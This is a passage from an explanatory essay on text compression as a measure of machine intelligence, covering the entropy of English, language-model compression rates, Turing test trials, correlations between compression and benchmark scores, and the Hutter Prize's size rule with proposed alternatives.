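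Context also makes it harder to compare people with machines. Shannon thought the entropy of English levelled off after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested this with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages, using an alphabet of 93 characters instead of 27. With 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. A model given several pages therefore has an advantage over a player given two lines. People might also improve with more context, but a guessing game that long would be tedious to play.

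Predictability also depends on the kind of text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 925 stories people had posted on Reddit. The model averaged 2.56 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bpc at three to four characters per token. The average was lower for children's stories and higher for poetry.

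*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites a much lower figure, 0.54 bits per byte, for Llama 3.1 405B on excerpts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. But a model may have seen public text during training, perhaps many times, and can then partly reproduce it. A low score on memorized text shows little about how well the model would predict new text. Shannon chose passages unfamiliar to the player for the same reason. Nncp avoids this problem because it starts untrained.

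Tacconelli (2026) used a new document to avoid testing a model on text it had memorized. The compressor, Nacrith, combines a 135-million-parameter language model with a simpler predictor that learns from the file. On a British government report on deprivation from October 2025, a year after the language model's release, it reached 0.723 bits per byte, not counting the model's weights. A compressor can therefore score well below one bit per byte without having memorized the test file.

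The document was easy to compress, though. Gzip needs 2.19 bits per byte for it and 2.85 for *Alice in Wonderland*. Nacrith needs 0.918 for *Alice*, even though the book was almost certainly in its training data. Official reports repeat their own terms and often reuse wording from earlier editions, which could also have been in a model's training data. People would probably find this document easier to predict than a novel too, but nobody tested them on it.

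### Did a machine pass the Turing test?

Llama 3.1 405B was also tested in the best-known Turing test trial. Jones and Bergen first released the study in 2025 and published the final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. Each judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes decided which was the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* adds that nearly 500 people took part, some students and the rest paid online volunteers, and that the researchers repeated the test with 15-minute conversations.

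Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Llama 56 percent of the time when the models were told to play a particular kind of person with a particular way of writing. Without this persona prompt, the rates fell to 36 percent for GPT-4.5 and 38 percent for Llama. Judges chose GPT-4o, an older model tested without a persona, 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, at 23 percent.

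GPT-4o is a far better predictor than GPT-2, so its poor result can hardly come from weak prediction. After a chatbot learns to predict text, companies train it further to be a helpful assistant, and a helpful assistant doesn't sound like a stranger chatting online. In Mahoney's formula, the persona prompt becomes part of q, the conversation so far, and makes a human reply more probable. It also gives the machine one consistent character to play.

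A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, so GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent does not show that it matched the human distribution. It did better than the people it was up against. A machine could also outscore people in Mahoney's 1999 version of the test, by giving the judge what he expects. Bergen, quoted by UC San Diego, attributed the models' success to humanlike mistakes and doubted that the machines could have worked out how to seem human on their own.

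Segersven and Henttonen tested that last point in a Finnish trial in May 2026 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt and expected it to fail, because Finnish is less common in training data and its everyday form differs much from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on slang and other features of language were wrong more often than right. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each. With only 36 judges, the trial could also have missed a modest ability to spot the machine.

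Other trials have been less favourable to machines. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one with over 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and recognized the models 60 percent of the time. The same paper notes that Turing's figures, five minutes and a 70 percent success rate for judges, were a prediction about the year 2000. The test has no official pass mark, and longer versions are harder for machines. Machines have passed short tests with ordinary judges, but there may still be differences that a judge would need thousands of characters to notice.

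The token-guessing experiments suggest that machines overtook people at prediction in about 2019 or 2020, but the first clear pass in a three-party Turing test didn't come until 2025. A finding by Scheibner and colleagues may help explain the delay. A model they trained soon learned nearly all it would from short contexts, but its use of long ones improved much more slowly. Short-range prediction accounts for most of the average score, while a conversation can fail because of one answer that contradicts something said ten minutes earlier.

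### How much text did it take?

While working on his doctorate around 2000, Mahoney also forecast how much text a program would have to learn from. In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, he plotted more than 30 published language models by size and bits per character. The trend reached Shannon's range between 10^8 and 10^10 characters of training text. He noted that this agreed with Turing's guess that AI would need 10^9 bits of memory.

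Mahoney's forecast was quite good for the compression score alone. Enwik9 has 10^9 characters, in the middle of his range, and nncp averages under 0.9 bits per byte while learning from almost nothing else. General-purpose models have used far more text. OLMo 2 1B, one of the four that Scheibner and colleagues tested, learned from 4 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10^13 characters. The model they trained themselves used at least a hundred times less data than those from large laboratories, so at most about 2 × 10^11 characters, or 20 times the top of Mahoney's range. It also came within Shannon's bounds.

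Mahoney's forecast looks much too low for systems that can pass a Turing test. DeepSeek V3, which predicts the Pile about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Badger and Neligeorge. At four characters per token, that is 6 × 10^13 characters, or 6,000 times Mahoney's upper figure. Developers may use more text than they need, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Mahoney was extrapolating to an average score, and conversation turned out to require more.

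Mahoney thinks later events support his view. In 2023 he wrote that the benchmark's results were proving useful, since its leading programs used the same kind of neural networks as the new chatbots. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) recalls his 1999 proposal and still holds that "prediction measures intelligence". He writes that AI has existed for three years, which dates its arrival to late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But he rejects the idea of a single threshold at which machines overtake people, writing that intelligence "is not a point on a line" and that computers have long been ahead on some tests.

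## Do large language models support compression as a measure of AI?

When Mahoney proposed compression as a test in 1999, no program could both predict text well and take an exam. Large language models can do both, so researchers can check whether the better predictors are also more capable. Most of the evidence indicates that they are, at least among models trained only to predict text. However, the benchmark's ranking counts the size of the program, which excludes these models, so the evidence doesn't validate the ranking.

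### Better predictors score higher on tests

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 publicly available models on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. All were base models, meaning their developers had trained them to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. To measure compression, the researchers collected about 330 million characters of web pages, code and mathematics papers from June to October 2023, text the models were unlikely to have been trained on. The compressed size didn't include the models' weights.

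The correlation between bits per character and average test score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every model fell exactly on a downward-sloping line. Scores typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points, and rewording the questions can change a score by that much.

The correlation was strong only when the compressed text covered the same subject as the test. It was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. If this holds for enwik9, which is encyclopedia text, compressing it is probably a better measure of a model's general knowledge than of its programming ability.

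Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series did better on the mathematics tests than their compression predicted. A separate check suggested that their training data had included some of the test questions, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit. This problem favours compression as a measure, because anyone can collect new text that no existing model has seen, while writing new exams takes a lot of work.

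Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried newer code models on the same Python tests and found no clear correlation between compression and scores. They attributed this to the testing, because some models lost marks for badly formatted answers and others had trained on similar exercises during pretraining. They therefore gave every model a little extra training on 4,995 examples in the expected format. They also added tests in more programming languages, and tests of explaining and repairing code as well as writing it.

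The correlation then returned, at −0.956, but with the logarithm of the score. On this curve, equal cuts in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. If one cut raises a score from 20 to 30 percent, the next raises it to 45 percent, not 40. The curve can't continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100 percent. It also fitted less well for individual tasks and for the database language SQL. But it suggests that small savings matter more in a model that already predicts well, perhaps because the model has already learned the easy patterns and the remaining bits depend on harder things.

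Neither study shows that compressing text better makes a program more capable. The models are nearly all transformers trained on similar material, and adding parameters or better data usually improves both prediction and test scores. It is also possible to lower the bits per character without affecting ability. The predictors for wiki tables in fx-cmix reduced the compressed size of enwik9, but nobody would expect them to help with an exam. Huang and colleagues restricted their study to well-trained models because the scores of weak ones are mostly noise, so the linear relationship they found may not extend to conventional compressors.

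### Assistants predict text worse

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is trained to make the highly rated ones more likely. Both methods can make a model much more useful, but they tend to make it worse at predicting ordinary text.

*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) compared models before and after this training. Its figures imply that Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model, went from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token, or roughly 0.63 to 0.78 bits per byte, on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. Compression worsened more in recent models, whose developers had used more elaborate reinforcement learning.

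Judged by compression alone, the assistant would be less intelligent than its base model, probably because the extra training favours good answers over typical ones. The machine that always answered "red" had the same problem, since it could please a judge but was useless as a compressor.

ByteDance also released a version of the base model trained without instruction data. Including that data changed compression by less than 0.002 bits per token but improved scores on some benchmarks. So even a base model can gain ability, or at least do better on tests, without predicting text any better.

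One defence is that a model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly makes them easier to use. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss of a base model predicted how well the finished assistant performed. On this view, researchers should measure compression before the model becomes an assistant, and treat the result as a measure of potential. This seems reasonable, but the more a model learns through reinforcement learning, the less well the base model's compression can predict the finished model's abilities.

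Longer reasoning raises a similar problem. A model that writes out its working can solve problems that it gets wrong when it answers immediately. Its compression score is the same either way, because its weights don't change. Adding a calculator or a search engine can also make a system more capable without changing the model inside it.

### Measuring the whole system

Compression can take tools into account if the compressor and decompressor both have them. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measured how many bits a system still needs once it can use its tools. They reversed each line in roughly the first megabyte of enwik8. A small language model needed 2.877 bits per byte to encode the reversed text directly, and 0.742 when the compressor and decompressor both had a tool for reversing lines.

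In 100 games of chess, a program that listed the legal moves reduced the compressed size from 9.8 to 6.5 bits per move. On 100 quiz questions, giving the model relevant documents reduced the compressed size of the answer from 24.5 to 6.2 bits. Irrelevant documents reduced it by only about 3 bits on average, and for 24 of the questions they made the answer harder to predict.

Qin and Zhang point out that measuring in bits can reveal progress that a success rate would miss. Suppose a tool raises the chance of a correct answer from one in 2^100 to one in 2^10. In a test of 100 attempts, the system would probably fail every time with or without the tool, even though the tool saves 90 bits.

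However, their method doesn't count the size of the tools or documents, and Mahoney's rule would. The code for reversing a line takes up almost no space, but a library of documents could be larger than enwik9. The experiments were also small and fairly artificial. They show that code length can measure what a tool contributes to a particular task, but not that a system's score on ordinary text would predict how well it uses tools.

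### Unfamiliar text

A model's compression score also depends on how much the text resembles its training data. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on about 100 megabytes each from three English sources and seven in other languages. On average, the model's compressed files were larger than the best conventional program's by 23 percent for the English texts and 85 percent for the others. The gap was largest for Hindi, at 265 percent.

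These figures understate how well language models can compress text. To save time, the researchers recorded only the rank the model gave each correct token, then compressed the list of ranks with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. Like the guess counts in Shannon's game, the ranks leave out how confident the model was in each prediction. The researchers had also reduced the precision of the model's weights to fit it onto an old graphics card. The Hindi sample consisted of very simple stories, which conventional programs compress unusually well.

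In their most interesting test, they replaced each letter in the English text of enwik8 with a different one, as in a simple cipher. The result looks like nonsense, but it has all the repetition and regularity of the original. Conventional compressors did just as well on it as before, while the language model's output grew from 28 to 63 percent of the original size. The model's performance depended heavily on its earlier training on English. A program like nncp, which learns from the file as it goes, should do about as well on the cipher as on the original.

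This matters when ranking models by a single file. A model trained mostly on Chinese might look weak on enwik9 and strong on a Chinese encyclopedia, even though its ability to reason would be the same.

### Chinchilla's two scores

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter, tested large language models on enwik9 itself. They reported a raw rate, which is the compressed size divided by the original size, and an adjusted rate, which adds the model's size to the compressed size.

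The largest model, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, had a raw rate of 8.3 percent, or 0.66 bits per byte, well below tufazip's 0.843. But its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so its adjusted rate was 14,008.3 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for gzip. Storing one gigabyte of Wikipedia with Chinchilla would take 140 gigabytes for the model and 83 megabytes for the text.

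| Model | Raw rate on enwik9 | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3% | 211.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla's raw rates may be partly due to memory, since its training data included Wikipedia. But the researchers also divided enwik9 into pieces of 2,048 bytes and made the models start afresh on each one. When they did the same to gzip, its rate rose from 32.3 to 48.1 percent. This may explain why Chinchilla 1B did slightly worse than cmix and nncp, even without counting its weights. Its 11.3 percent is still far better than the 28 percent that Haddadi and Teahan got on enwik8 from a model of similar size, which suggests that their method lost much of the compression such a model can achieve.

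Memorization can't explain all of Chinchilla's success. The 70B model was trained mainly on text, but it also compressed images better than PNG and recorded speech better than FLAC, the standard lossless formats. It did this by picking up patterns in the earlier part of each sample and using them to predict what came next. This is better evidence of a general ability than the Wikipedia result, though the compressed sizes again exclude the model's weights.

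### What fits under the limit?

Counting the weights rules out almost every model that people use. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 53 million parameters would be larger than tufazip's total of about 105 million bytes, so it would rank below tufazip even if its compressed file were empty. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had more than twice as many parameters.

The real limit is tighter, because the compressed file also takes up space. If a model could match Chinchilla 70B's raw rate, its file would be 83 million bytes, leaving about 22 million for the program, enough for 11 million parameters. Storing each parameter in four bits would raise that to about 45 million, which is still tiny for a language model.

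With a bigger file, the weights would add less to the compressed size per byte of text. At the rates above, Chinchilla 70B would overtake gzip after about 580 gigabytes of similar text, and tufazip after about 6 terabytes. Even 6 terabytes is optimistic, since tufazip learns as it goes and would probably compress better on a longer file.

Size alone doesn't disqualify a network, however. Nncp and tufazip both have far more than 53 million weights, but the decompressor relearns nearly all of them. The rule penalizes knowledge from outside the file. A billion-parameter network that started from scratch would be acceptable under Mahoney's rules, but it would have only one gigabyte to learn from.

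### Why one gigabyte?

Mahoney chose a gigabyte of text partly because he estimated that someone who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening gets through about that much language in a lifetime. At one bit per character, a gigabyte compresses to 10^9 bits. This matches Turing's guess about the memory a machine would need and Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate of how much people hold in long-term memory.

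He also gave two reasons against a larger file. The practical reason was that the best compressors keep statistics on everything they have read, and a computer with a gigabyte of memory would have to discard some of those statistics. Better hardware has since removed most of that problem.

The other reason, which Mahoney considered more important, was that more data would lead to "inferior models". People can tell whether a sentence they have never seen is correct because they know grammar and understand what it means. With a collection as large as Google's, he argued, a program could instead count how often a phrase occurs. It might predict well without learning any rules, but it would need far more text than necessary.

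Developers later did what he had advised against, and the models got better. Yuan and colleagues measured a small model, TinyLlama, at several points in its training. Between 0.5 and 3 trillion tokens, its loss on their mixed text fell from 3.29 to 2.74 bits per token. For a much larger Qwen model, going from 7 to 18 trillion tokens reduced the loss only from 2.518 to 2.507. More text brought diminishing gains, but it didn't make the models worse.

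Counting turned out to be a poor shortcut because there are so many plausible sentences that most long ones never appear in any collection of text, however large. To predict them, a model has to generalize from its training text, and the models trained on the most text have usually been the best at this.

Mahoney was right about efficiency, though. DeepSeek V3 learned from roughly 60,000 times as much text as he thought a person encounters in a lifetime. A limit of one gigabyte makes sense if the goal is to learn language from as little text as people do, but it is an obstacle to building or identifying the most capable system.

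### Predicting text that doesn't exist yet

The writer Gwern Branwen makes this criticism in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026). Branwen admires the theory behind the prize but thinks it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from giving researchers convenient test files. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte would need about 800 terabytes of text to make up for the extra terabyte. Progress in AI has come largely from models of this kind, and a one-gigabyte contest can't measure that progress.

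Branwen suggests dropping the penalty for program size and testing models on text from the future. Contestants could train on any existing text, including Wikipedia, and submit a frozen program. The organizers would run every program with the same amount of computing power and measure how well it predicted the next month's or year's edits to Wikipedia. No program could have memorized those edits, because they would not have been written yet. The task would also test some knowledge of the world, such as which facts are likely to go out of date.

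A second change would be to give every contestant the current champion's predictions to use alongside their own. The score would be the number of bits a program saved beyond the current best, so copying the champion would score zero. A small team could then contribute a useful correction without first building a model as good as the champion. In the present contests, people can already build on published winners, as the successors of cmix do, but they have to fit the result within the size limit.

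Huang and colleagues did something close to the first part of this plan when they tested models on recent text and ignored model size. Their results suggest that such a contest would track ability much better than the present ranking does, at least for base models. But contestants with equal computing power at test time could have very different amounts for training, so wealthy companies would have a large advantage, which Hutter wanted to avoid. The test text would also keep changing, which would make it harder to compare results ten years apart, whereas anyone can still run a program from 2006 on enwik9 and compare it with today's.

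There is also a good case for counting the program's size because, as Branwen acknowledges, this removes any benefit from memorizing the file. Researchers don't have to investigate what a model was trained on, as Huang and colleagues did with Qwen, or wonder how much of Wikipedia Chinchilla had memorized.

Testing on future text would solve the memorization problem too, but it wouldn't distinguish a program that learns quickly from one that was trained on more text. If one model needs a gigabyte of text to reach a certain level and another needs 10,000 gigabytes, they would get the same score in Branwen's contest, but the first would win easily under Mahoney's rule. People learn language from about as much text as enwik9 contains, so it is reasonable to want an AI to learn from little data, and tests of finished models rarely measure this ability.
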